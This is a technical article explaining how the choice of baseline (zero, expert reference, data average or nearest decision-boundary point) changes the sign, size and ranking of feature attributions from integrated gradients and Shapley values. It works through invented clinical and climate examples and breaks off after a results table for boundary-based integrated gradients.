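# Choosing the baseline in feature attribution: decision boundary, expert reference or average value

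## What a baseline is and why attribution needs one

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input features, and returns a score. The features might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the score the probability that the photograph shows a goldfinch. Or the features might be a patient's blood test results, and the score the patient's risk of kidney failure. An attribution method gives each feature a number, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. People want these numbers because a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic, has too many weights for anyone to follow the calculation.

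A feature can only raise a score compared with something. An attribution method compares the actual input x with a second input x', called the *baseline*, which has a value for every feature. Many people who use these methods never choose a baseline and don't know that their software uses a default.

Even the simplest model needs one. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: F(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n. The obvious answer to "how much did feature i contribute?" is w_i x_i. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that this answer is correct only if the comparison is with an input of all zeros. The complete answer is

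contribution of feature i = w_i(x_i − x'_i)

and the obvious one is the special case where x'_i = 0.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. An investor puts $100,000 into one asset and $1,000 into another. A linear model predicts the investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first sum plus 10 times the second, which comes to $115,000. If the baseline is investing nothing, the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. If the baseline is a sibling who put the same $100,000 into the first asset and nothing into the second, the first investment contributes $0 and the second $10,000, which is the difference between the predictions for the investor and the sibling. The model and the investor are the same in both cases, and only the baseline has changed.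 Which baseline is better depends on what someone wants to know, and can't be settled by studying the model's weights.

### Integrated gradients

The weights 1.05 and 10 are slopes, which give the change in output per extra dollar. They help in deciding where to put the next dollar, but they don't by themselves show what the dollars already in the account contributed. In a linear model, we can turn slopes into contributions by multiplying, because each slope is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the slope of the score with respect to each feature (together these slopes form the *gradient*) changes from one input to the next, and at the input of interest it can be useless.

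An attribution that relies on the slope at the input can miss a feature's contribution because of *saturation*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function of one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 2, the score rises from 0 to 1, and the feature must get all the credit because it is the only one. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so an attribution that relies on it gives the feature none.

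Large networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article in the journal Distill, fades a photograph in from a baseline image and plots the score that the image classifier Inception V4 gives to the correct label. The score rises sharply early in the fade and then barely changes. A gradient taken at the finished photograph reflects only the flat part of the curve, so it misses the earlier rise.

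The remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues is to collect slopes over the whole trip instead of only at its end. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the input, so that the point a fraction α of the way along is x' + α(x − x'). Average the slope for feature i over the line, then multiply by the distance that the feature moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i] dα

This is *integrated gradients*. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½. The feature moved by 2, so its attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. For a linear model, the slope is always w_i, so the formula reduces to w_i(x_i − x'_i).

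Integrated gradients also has a bookkeeping property called *completeness*: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The proof is short. Let g(α) be the score at the point α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

with the slopes measured at that point. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x'), and the right side becomes the sum of the IG_i. The function does have to behave reasonably along the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, mention the larger of two features, max(x_1, x_2), on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two features tie at every point of that path, so the slopes don't exist anywhere on it.

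Completeness gives an attribution its units. If a feature gets +0.2, it contributes 0.2 to the change from the baseline's score to the actual score. The baseline is therefore essential to the attribution, because the method divides the difference between these two scores among the features.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, and they advise developers to check that the attributions add up as completeness requires. This check is a good test of the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the baseline is a good choice, because completeness holds for every x'.

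### Baseline Shapley values

The other main method gets from x' to x by flipping features one at a time. It descends from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on how the players in a cooperative game should share what they have won together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define the version that uses a baseline. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's score when the features in S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. Start with everything at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values in some order, and note how far the score moves at each switch. The *baseline Shapley value* of a feature is its average movement over all possible orders:

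φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Completeness holds because each step in an ordering starts where the last one ended, so the changes in F add up to F(x) − F(x'), and averaging over orderings preserves that total.

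Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same total differently. For the function (x_1 + x_2)³, with the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, the total is 216. Integrated gradients splits it 180 to 36, in proportion to the inputs. For the Shapley value, x_1 adds 125 if it goes first and 215 if it goes second, which averages to 170 and leaves 46 for x_2. The gap is larger relative to the total for min(x_1, x_2) at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

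The two methods are still closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if each feature's change is split into many small steps and Shapley values are computed for the steps, the result approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink, provided the function is smooth. The more practical difference is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require the score for every possible set of features, and 20 features already give more than a million sets.

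Changing the baseline can change the attributions even when changing the method does not. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the product x_1x_2 at the input (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), two attribution methods both assign ½ to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), both assign 0 to x_1 and 1 to x_2. Sarpong and Commey consider the two results valid answers to different questions, though some critics see this dependence on the baseline as a sign that attributions are unreliable.

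The theory doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that a short list of axioms singles out integrated gradients. Other mathematicians then found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since repaired the claim with four different sets of axioms. All of these results take the baseline x' as given, so they help someone choose a method once the baseline has been chosen.

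### Missing features

The baseline was originally meant to represent *absence*, an idea usually called *missingness*. People assign blame by imagining that a cause was absent and asking what would have happened, and Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attribution to work the same way.

In game theory, a player can be left out of a coalition because the game defines a payoff for every possible set of players. But a neural network needs a value for every input, so an image classifier with 10,000 inputs can't run with one left blank. One could train a new network without the feature, but the explanation would then be about the new network. People therefore pick a number, called the baseline, to represent an absent feature. Ancona and colleagues note that this number has to be a possible input value, so with a black baseline, a "missing" pixel is indistinguishable from one that is black in the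 original image.

Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should have a score near zero and contain no signal. When the score is near zero, the attributions divide up the prediction itself, so a reader can largely ignore the baseline when interpreting them. The second requirement is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline for explaining an "elephant" prediction, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues choose a black image. They accept that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but they expect a black image to show edges more cleanly.

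### The zero baseline

A black image is a list of zeros, and zero has become the default baseline well beyond images. One argument for it is that an all-zero input produces a score of exactly zero for every class if the network's layers add no constant terms and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin. Ancona and colleagues report that ordinary networks often come close to this, and they call the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary". Zero has a different justification in text models, which first turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word, even though no actual word has one.

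Some attribution methods have a baseline of zero built in. Gradient-times-input multiplies the slope at x by x_i itself, rather than by the difference between x_i and a chosen baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it is distributed among the input features. It also measures from zero unless modified. A scientist who chooses either method is therefore also choosing a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

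In integrated gradients, a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however heavily the network relies on it, because the formula multiplies by (x_i − x'_i). Baseline Shapley values behave the same way, since replacing the feature with its baseline value doesn't change the input. This is the right result for a feature that really is missing, and Sarpong and Commey list it among the standard axioms. But a zero baseline also hides the contribution of a feature that is present and happens to equal zero. With a black baseline, for example, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution for the label "killer whale". A baseline of another colour creates the same problem for parts of the image in that colour.

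*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the hypothetical example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The model flags a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives blood sugar an attribution of zero.

Any single baseline has a blind spot at its own value, so replacing zero with another constant only moves the blind spot. For blood sugar, a doctor would presumably want it at a healthy level, where there is nothing to explain.

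A baseline of zero can also produce attributions that explain something the researcher didn't want to know. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature, free of natural year-to-year variation, from a map of one year's temperatures. It returned 15.4°C for a simulated map of 2022 and almost 0°C for a map of zeros. The attributions therefore explained why the planet is at 15.4°C instead of freezing point, and they assigned most of the difference to the belt between 55°S and 55°N. This is correct but of little use to someone who wants to know what has warmed since the nineteenth century.

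"Zero" also means different things in different studies. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1, which makes a baseline of zero a uniform mid-grey, not a blank page. If a programmer first subtracts each feature's average, as is common with tables of measurements, an all-zero input has the average value for every feature.

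Clinical papers from 2026 still use zero as a baseline. *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-zero recording as the baseline to explain a model that diagnoses heart conditions from electrocardiograms. This is a flat line, which on a hospital monitor suggests a stopped heart or a loose electrode. Examples were kept only if their attributions summed to within 15% of the change in score, but a flat line passes this completeness check as easily as any other baseline. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues, 2026) predicts which intensive-care patients will need dialysis, from inputs that include glucose and creatinine. It gives an all-zero sequence as an example of "absence of signal". If the inputs are in ordinary units, this baseline has the same problem as a blood sugar of zero. If they are measured from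 the average, zero represents a typical patient, not an absence of signal.

*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-zero embedding, described as "uninformative", as the baseline for a model built from the records of 75 million patients. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, a paper on Parkinson's disease, uses a black volume as the baseline for brain scans. *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, a study of type 2 diabetes, uses black pixels, though it notes that the choice "can be ambiguous".

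A baseline of zero is easier to defend where zero means that nothing is there. *Interpreting MALDI imaging data for rare types of ampullary cancer* uses an all-zero mass spectrum, and zero intensity at a given mass means that the instrument recorded nothing there. Rescaling the data can change what zero means. In *An interpretable physics-informed graph neural network for forecasting longitudinal tau progression*, Balaji, Song and colleagues (2026) forecast the build-up of tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. They rescale each patient's first brain scan so that the region with the lowest reading becomes 0. Zero in data scaled like this is the level in that patient's least affected region, which may still contain some tau.

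Three alternatives to a zero baseline have serious defenders. A *decision-boundary baseline* is an input whose score is exactly at the threshold between two decisions, so the attributions explain why the actual input's score ended up on one side. An *expert-reference baseline* is an input that domain experts consider normal, healthy or otherwise the right comparison. An *average-value baseline* is the mean of the data. Another version uses a large set of data points as baselines, computes a separate attribution against each one and averages the results.

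## One patient, three baselines: how sign and size change

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care. It takes two blood test results. Creatinine (c, in mg/dL) is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys are failing. Lactate (l, in mmol/L) builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The model, which is invented for this example, is

f = 2c + l − 5

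The output is in log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the patient will need intensive care to the probability that they won't. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, which we'll use as the decision threshold.

One patient has a creatinine of 1.4 and a lactate of 3.0, so f = 2.8 + 3.0 − 5 = 0.8, a probability of about 69%. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values both attribute 2(1.4 − c') to creatinine and 3.0 − l' to lactate. For this patient, the attributions therefore depend only on the choice of baseline values c' and l'.

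| Baseline | c' | l' | Output at baseline | Creatinine's attribution | Lactate's attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert normal | 0.9 | 1.0 | −2.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Average of the hospital's patients | 1.6 | 2.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Nearest point on the decision boundary | 1.08 | 2.84 | 0 | +0.64 | +0.16 | +0.8 |

The expert values are those of a healthy person. The hospital's averages are higher because people in hospital tend to be ill. The boundary point is the closest pair of values that scores exactly 0. The shortest route there follows the gradient, so both attributions have the same sign.

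### Sign

This patient's creatinine raises the score by 1.0 relative to a healthy person but lowers it by 0.4 relative to the average patient in the hospital. Both numbers are correct, since the patient's creatinine is above normal but below the hospital average. A doctor who sees only the −0.4 could be misled into concluding that the patient's kidneys are fine.

In a linear model, the sign of a feature's attribution depends on the sign of its weight and on whether the patient's value is above or below the baseline. Changing the baseline therefore flips the attribution's sign only if the patient's value lies between the old baseline and the new one. Creatinine flips because the patient's value, 1.4, lies between 0.9 and 1.6. Lactate can't flip here because the patient's value, 3.0, is above all three baselines.

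Part of this carries over to more complicated models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, and the path from the baseline only moves features upward, no attribution is negative. By the same reasoning, a feature below its baseline value can't get a positive attribution from integrated gradients in such a model. The size of an attribution is less predictable. According to *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022), only baseline Shapley values guarantee that raising a feature in such a model, with everything else fixed, never lowers that feature's attribution.

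A positive attribution means that the feature's difference from its baseline raised the score, which doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn separate the two claims by dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from its baseline, which gives a per-unit attribution. For creatinine this is 1.0/0.5, −0.4/−0.2 or 0.64/0.32, all of which equal 2, the model's weight. The three baselines therefore give the same per-unit attribution for creatinine, and differ only in how far, and in which direction, this patient's value lies from them.

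### Size and percentage shares

The totals in the table differ because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the baseline, which is 3.0 for the healthy baseline and only 0.6 for the hospital average. Lactate's attribution is more than twelve times as large with the expert baseline as with the boundary baseline, although the patient's lactate and the model's weight for it are the same. A small attribution may only mean that the patient's value is close to the baseline value.

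Switching from the expert baseline to the hospital average subtracts 1.4 from every patient's creatinine attribution, so the differences between patients stay the same. A second patient with a creatinine of 2.0 would get +2.2 against the expert baseline and +0.8 against the average, in both cases 1.2 more than the first patient. Switching to the nearest boundary point doesn't preserve these differences, because each patient has a different boundary point.

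Converting attributions to percentages of their total does not reliably put the three rows on a common scale. With the expert baseline, the percentages are easy to interpret: creatinine accounts for 33% of the total and lactate for 67%. With the hospital average, creatinine accounts for −67% and lactate for +167%. These figures are correct but nearly impossible to interpret, because the two attributions partly cancel and the total is smaller than lactate's attribution alone. If the hospital's average lactate were 2.5 instead of 2.0, the total would shrink to 0.1 and the shares would become −400% and +500%, even though creatinine's attribution would still be −0.4.

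Dividing each absolute value by their sum, here 1.4, keeps every share between 0% and 100%. The shares become 29% for creatinine and 71% for lactate. These are close to the expert baseline's 33% and 67%, so a reader would think the two baselines give similar results, even though creatinine raises the score under only one of them.

### Ranking

Lactate's attribution is twice creatinine's against the expert baseline, but only a quarter of it against the boundary baseline. Creatinine has twice lactate's weight, so it ranks first whenever its distance from the baseline is more than half of lactate's. Lactate ranks first against the expert baseline because the patient's lactate is 2.0 above the healthy value and the creatinine only 0.5 above. The shortest route to the boundary moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so creatinine moves twice as far as lactate. Each unit also has twice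 the weight, so creatinine's attribution is four times as large.

That ratio would be the same for every patient. Someone with a normal creatinine of 0.9 and a lactate of 4.5 has a score of 1.3, and with the nearest boundary point as the baseline, 80% of that score is still attributed to creatinine. For a linear model, the ranking from this baseline reflects the weights and does not show which of the patient's results is unusual.

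The nearest boundary point also depends on the units. Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, where 1 mg/dL is about 88.4 µmol/L. Rewriting the model in these units changes neither its predictions nor the attributions against the expert and average baselines. But the weight for creatinine shrinks to about 0.023, and a different boundary point is now nearest. The path to that point consists almost entirely of lowering lactate, which gets more than 99% of the total attribution. Anyone who uses a nearest-point baseline therefore has to decide how to scale the features first.

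A zero baseline has a similar weakness, because the attributions can depend on how a feature is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and sex. If the programmer codes male as 0, a male subject's sex gets an attribution of 0. If the programmer codes male as 1 and adjusts the model to match, the attribution is −10. With a baseline of average values, the coding makes no difference, though the average person is then partly male and partly female.

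### The question behind each baseline

A doctor who uses the expert baseline is asking why this patient's score is higher than a healthy person's. The main reason is lactate, with some contribution from creatinine. With the hospital average, the doctor is asking why the score is higher than an average patient's at this hospital. Lactate is the only reason, since this patient's creatinine is better than average. With the boundary baseline, the doctor is asking how much each test adds to the score along the shortest route from the threshold to this patient. In these units, most of the increase comes from creatinine.

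*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* concludes that the application must determine the baseline, and warns that neither zero nor the mean is always suitable.

Changing the baseline changes the question for real networks too. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network that estimated a global temperature of 15.4°C from a map of 2022. They also explained that estimate against three maps from the same climate simulation. The attributions added up to +1.3°C against the average for 1850–1880, −0.3°C against 2025, and −2.6°C against the average for 2070–2100, where they were negative across most of the globe. The Himalayas mattered a great deal in the comparison with 1850–1880 and much less in the comparison with a map of zeros.

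*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When the baseline was a sample of the general population, age and sex had large attributions. When the man was compared with other older men instead, sex had no attribution, age had a smaller one, and physical activity became much more important because he was active for his age. An epidemiologist would probably want the second comparison, but it would badly mislead someone checking whether the network relies on sex.

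### A U-shaped risk

In the creatinine model, more is always worse. Many medical risks don't work like this. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, mention body mass index and blood pressure as measurements where the risk may be U-shaped, so that both low and high values are dangerous. Potassium is another, and a simple invented score for it is

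g = (k − 4)²

where k is the patient's potassium in mmol/L. The score is lowest at a healthy 4. A patient with k = 3 has a score of 1. There is only one feature, so completeness gives it the whole difference, g(3) − g(k'), whichever attribution method we use.

The expert baseline is 4, and the average is 5.5, as it might be on a ward of patients with kidney failure. The decision threshold is g = 0.5, so the nearest boundary point is k ≈ 3.29. The last row of the table adds a baseline of 5, which is slightly too high.

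| Baseline k' | Score at baseline | Attribution | Part from slope | Part from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (expert) | 0 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 5.5 (average) | 2.25 | −1.25 | +5 | −6.25 |
| 3.29 (boundary) | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.59 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | +4 | −4 |

The last two columns follow *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which splits a feature's own contribution into terms. The first term is the slope at the patient's value times the distance from the baseline, and it is the only term in a linear model. The second comes from the curvature and grows with the square of the distance. The baseline of 3.29 is close to the patient's value, so the curvature hardly matters and the first term alone is roughly right. With a baseline of 5.5, the first term alone would give +5, but the true contribution is −1.25.

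The rule for sign flips also fails. The patient's potassium of 3 is below both baselines, 4 and 5.5, rather than between them, yet the sign still changes. The attribution is positive against 4, because the patient is in more danger than someone at 4, and negative against 5.5, because the patient is in less danger than someone at 5.5. When the risk is curved, we can't tell the sign from which value is larger, so we have to compare the scores at the two points.

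The per-unit attribution now also depends on the baseline. It is −1 against the expert baseline and +0.5 against the average, so potassium appears to lower the risk per unit with the first and raise it with the second. Each figure is an average slope over a different stretch of the curve.

With a baseline of 5, potassium's attribution is zero even though the patient's value is 3. On the path from 5 to 3, the risk falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 1, and integrated gradients adds these two changes, which cancel. So an attribution of zero doesn't show that the patient's value is normal or that the model ignores the feature. Effects can also cancel inside a network. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) built a small network in which one input feature raises the output through one chain of units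 and lowers it equally through another. For some input values, the feature's attribution is zero even though it is active in both chains.

For an average-value baseline, we can either use the mean as a single baseline or compute an attribution against every patient and average the results. The two methods agree for creatinine but differ for potassium, because the model's response to potassium is curved. Suppose half the ward has a potassium of 4.5 and half has 6.5, so the mean is 5.5. The attributions against the two groups are +0.75 and −5.25, which average to −2.25, while the attribution against the mean is −1.25.

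### Absolute values

Many people discard the signs before they look at the results. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots absolute values, and *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping only the absolute values as common practice.

There is a decent reason to use the absolute values of gradients for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) gives the example of a ball, which has positive gradients if it is pale on a dark background and negative ones if it is dark on a pale background. Absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, where the pen stroke is always white. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes drawing separate maps for positive and negative gradients, which avoids having to choose whether to keep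 the sign.

Absolute values are also useful for summarising a model over many patients. If the baseline is the hospital average and the model is linear, each feature's signed attributions average to exactly zero across the hospital's patients, because the attributions for patients above the feature's mean cancel those for patients below it. This would make every feature look useless, so common software averages the absolute values instead. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten used this summary somewhere in their work. Some pointed out that it can miss a feature that is rarely present but has a large effect when it is.

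For a single patient, the case for dropping the signs is much weaker. Without signs, the attributions in the hospital-average row are 0.4 and 1.0. They add up to 1.4, but the score differed by only 0.6, so completeness no longer holds. Worse, a creatinine value that lowered the score now looks like a second cause for concern. Morasso and colleagues also object to dropping signs in medicine, because doctors need to know whether an increase or a decrease in a measurement points to disease. Keeping the attribution's sign isn't enough to tell them. The low potassium, for example, has an attribution of +1 against the expert baseline, even though the patient needs more potassium. Morasso and colleagues prefer the nearest boundary point as the baseline, which makes every attribution positive, so they recommend looking separately at the average slope and at the distance from the baseline.

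Discarding signs can also make different methods look more alike than they are. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested five methods on a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system often used in weather research. They added up absolute values for their plots, but found in the full results that one family of methods differed from another most sharply in sign. Sarpong and Commey want every study to state whether its scores are signed, absolute or rescaled, since readers can't tell from a finished chart.

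## The case for a decision-boundary baseline

People usually build a classifier to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bank should grant a loan or a hospital should move a patient to intensive care. The score affects the decision only by falling above or below a threshold. Supporters of a decision-boundary baseline conclude that an explanation should start at a point where the model favours neither answer and account for what moved the score away from it.

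With a decision-boundary baseline, the score at the baseline is 0, so completeness makes the attributions add up to f(x). Their total always has the same sign as the decision, and its size is the margin. A healthy person's values can give a total with the opposite sign. In the invented intensive-care model, f = 2c + l − 5, a new patient with a creatinine of 1.2 and a lactate of 2.5 scores −0.1, just below the threshold, and stays on the ward. Against a healthy person's 0.9 and 1.0, creatinine gets +0.6 and lactate gets +1.5. Both attributions are positive, so they don't explain to a doctor why the patient fell below the threshold. With a boundary baseline, the attributions would add up to −0.1.

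The idea goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* studied classifiers whose score is positive if an image contains, say, a cat and negative if it doesn't. They wanted each pixel's contribution "relative to the state of maximal uncertainty", which means relative to an input x' with f(x') = 0. They call such an input a root point. Their formula multiplies a slope by a distance:

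R_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with the slope measured at x'

This is similar to integrated gradients but cruder, because it uses one slope instead of an average over the path. It is accurate only if x' is close to x, so Bach and colleagues ask for a nearby root. They explain that the slope at x itself is unsuitable because following it downhill may lead to a dip in the score that is still on the "cat" side, so it can be a poor guide to what separates the image from the boundary. To find a root, they suggest taking an input that the classifier puts on the other side and searching along the line between it and x. If the score changes continuously, it must pass through zero somewhere on that line.

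### The same quantile for every feature

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines a *neutrality value* α as the model output at which the user's choice flips. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network of fully connected layers.) For example, a bank might lend when the output is below α and refuse when it is above. On this view, a feature is missing when the model gives the user no basis for the choice. Izzo and colleagues object to averaging over many data points as baselines partly because the user then can't set the output from which the attributions are measured.

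Fixing the output leaves most of the baseline open. In the intensive-care model, every pair of values with 2c + l = 5 scores exactly 0. Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with a rule they call fairness, which puts every feature at the same quantile p of its own distribution. If p is 0.3, for instance, 30% of patients have a lower creatinine than the baseline and 30% have a lower lactate. A feature with a negative weight goes to quantile 1 − p instead:

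x'_i = Q_i(p) if w_i > 0, and x'_i = Q_i(1 − p) if w_i ≤ 0

Here Q_i(p) is the value that a fraction p of the data falls below.

The existence proof depends on the reversal for negative weights. A single-layer model sums the weighted features and passes the result through a continuous function that never decreases. At p = 0, every feature has the value that lowers the output most, so the output is at its minimum. At p = 1, the output is at its maximum. As p rises from 0 to 1, every feature moves in the direction that raises the output, and the output changes continuously. By the intermediate value theorem, it must equal α for some p. If the function is strictly increasing, there is only one such baseline.

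Suppose creatinine and lactate in the hospital are normally distributed, creatinine with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.4, and lactate with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.8. Moving both features z standard deviations from their means gives a score of 0.2 + 1.6z, which is 0 at z = −0.125. The baseline is therefore a creatinine of 1.55 and a lactate of 1.90, both at about the 45th percentile. The patient from the earlier table, with a creatinine of 1.4, a lactate of 3.0 and a score of 0.8, gets −0.30 for creatinine and +1.10 for lactate, so lactate put the patient over the threshold even though creatinine lowered the score.

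The proof assumes that every feature varies continuously. A yes-or-no feature such as sex breaks this assumption because its quantile function jumps from 0 to 1, which can make the output skip α. In practice, the algorithm raises p in small steps and accepts an output within a chosen tolerance of α.

A neutral baseline is harder to find in deeper networks because a feature may raise the score through one unit and lower it through another, so no single direction of movement is guaranteed to raise the output. Izzo and colleagues work backwards from the output. They treat the output unit as a single-layer model whose inputs are the units of the last hidden layer, and find fair values for those units that make the output neutral. Each value becomes the target for the unit that produces it, and the procedure repeats down to the input features. A unit that feeds several units in the next layer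 has several targets, so it needs a separate copy for each.

The number of baselines is the product of the layer widths, so it grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. A small network with five hidden layers of ten units would need 100,000 baselines. Removing a feature then requires giving each copy its own replacement value, and the baseline no longer corresponds to a single patient. Izzo and colleagues tested the method only on fairly small problems, with five features in the synthetic data and 23 in the credit-card records.

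### The nearest point on the boundary

Bach and colleagues wanted a nearby root, so another way to narrow the choice is to require the nearest one. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) say that a good root should remove the object the classifier has detected and change as little else as possible. For a photograph of a building, their ideal root is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so that only the building can receive credit.

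For a linear model, we can work out the attributions exactly. Let f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b, and write |w|² for the sum of the squared weights. The shortest route from x to the boundary runs along the gradient, which is the list of weights, so x' = x − t·w for some number t. Substituting this into the model gives f(x') = f(x) − t|w|². Setting that to zero gives t = f(x)/|w|², so feature i moves by x_i − x'_i = f(x)w_i/|w|². Multiply by the slope w_i:

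attribution of feature i = f(x) × w_i² / |w|²

With squared weights of 4 and 1, this gives the 0.64 and 0.16 in the earlier table. Montavon and colleagues derive the same formula for a single unit of a network and call it the w²-rule.

The formula gives a score to every feature with a non-zero weight, even if the feature's value is zero or average. But because the formula squares each weight, every attribution has the same sign as f(x), so the sign can't show how an individual feature affected the result. If the patient is above the threshold, both tests count as reasons for intensive care, even if one of the results is excellent.

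The two founding papers, which share five authors and date from the same year, differ on whether this is a flaw. Montavon and colleagues list the absence of negative scores as a desirable property, assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. Bach and colleagues discuss another formula that gives every feature the sign of f(x), and call this "not a realistic interpretation" for many classification problems. Bach and colleagues seem right about most medical uses, where a doctor expects some results to count against a diagnosis. The best defence of the nearest point is that it has a narrower purpose, which is to show the smallest change that would have undone the decision. No step on the shortest route works against that change, so there is no contrary evidence to report.

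Montavon and colleagues also tried the nearest root on a network they trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The scores from a single slope at the root were mostly positive and fell mainly on the right digit, but they added up to much less than the network's output. Montavon and colleagues therefore applied the decomposition to one unit at a time. Another solution is to keep the boundary point and integrate the slopes along the path, which restores completeness.

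### Boundary-based integrated gradients

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that only the direction perpendicular to the boundary faithfully explains a linear classifier's decision. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and its boundary is made of flat segments. The gradient at an input x is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the linear function in x's region applied everywhere, but the real boundary may lie in another region and have a different orientation.

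As a remedy, Wang and colleagues use the nearest input that gets a different label as the baseline for integrated gradients. They call this method *boundary-based integrated gradients*, or BIG. Finding the exact nearest point is computationally intractable for networks of this kind, so they use adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for a tiny change that makes a classifier make a mistake. They run three attacks and keep the closest result.

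They tested BIG on a standard ResNet50 image classifier, using 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the labelled object. The table compares BIG with ordinary integrated gradients from a zero baseline, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), and the plain gradient at the boundary point.

| Measure | BIG | Ordinary integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Gradient at the boundary point |
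|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Share of positive attribution inside the box | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
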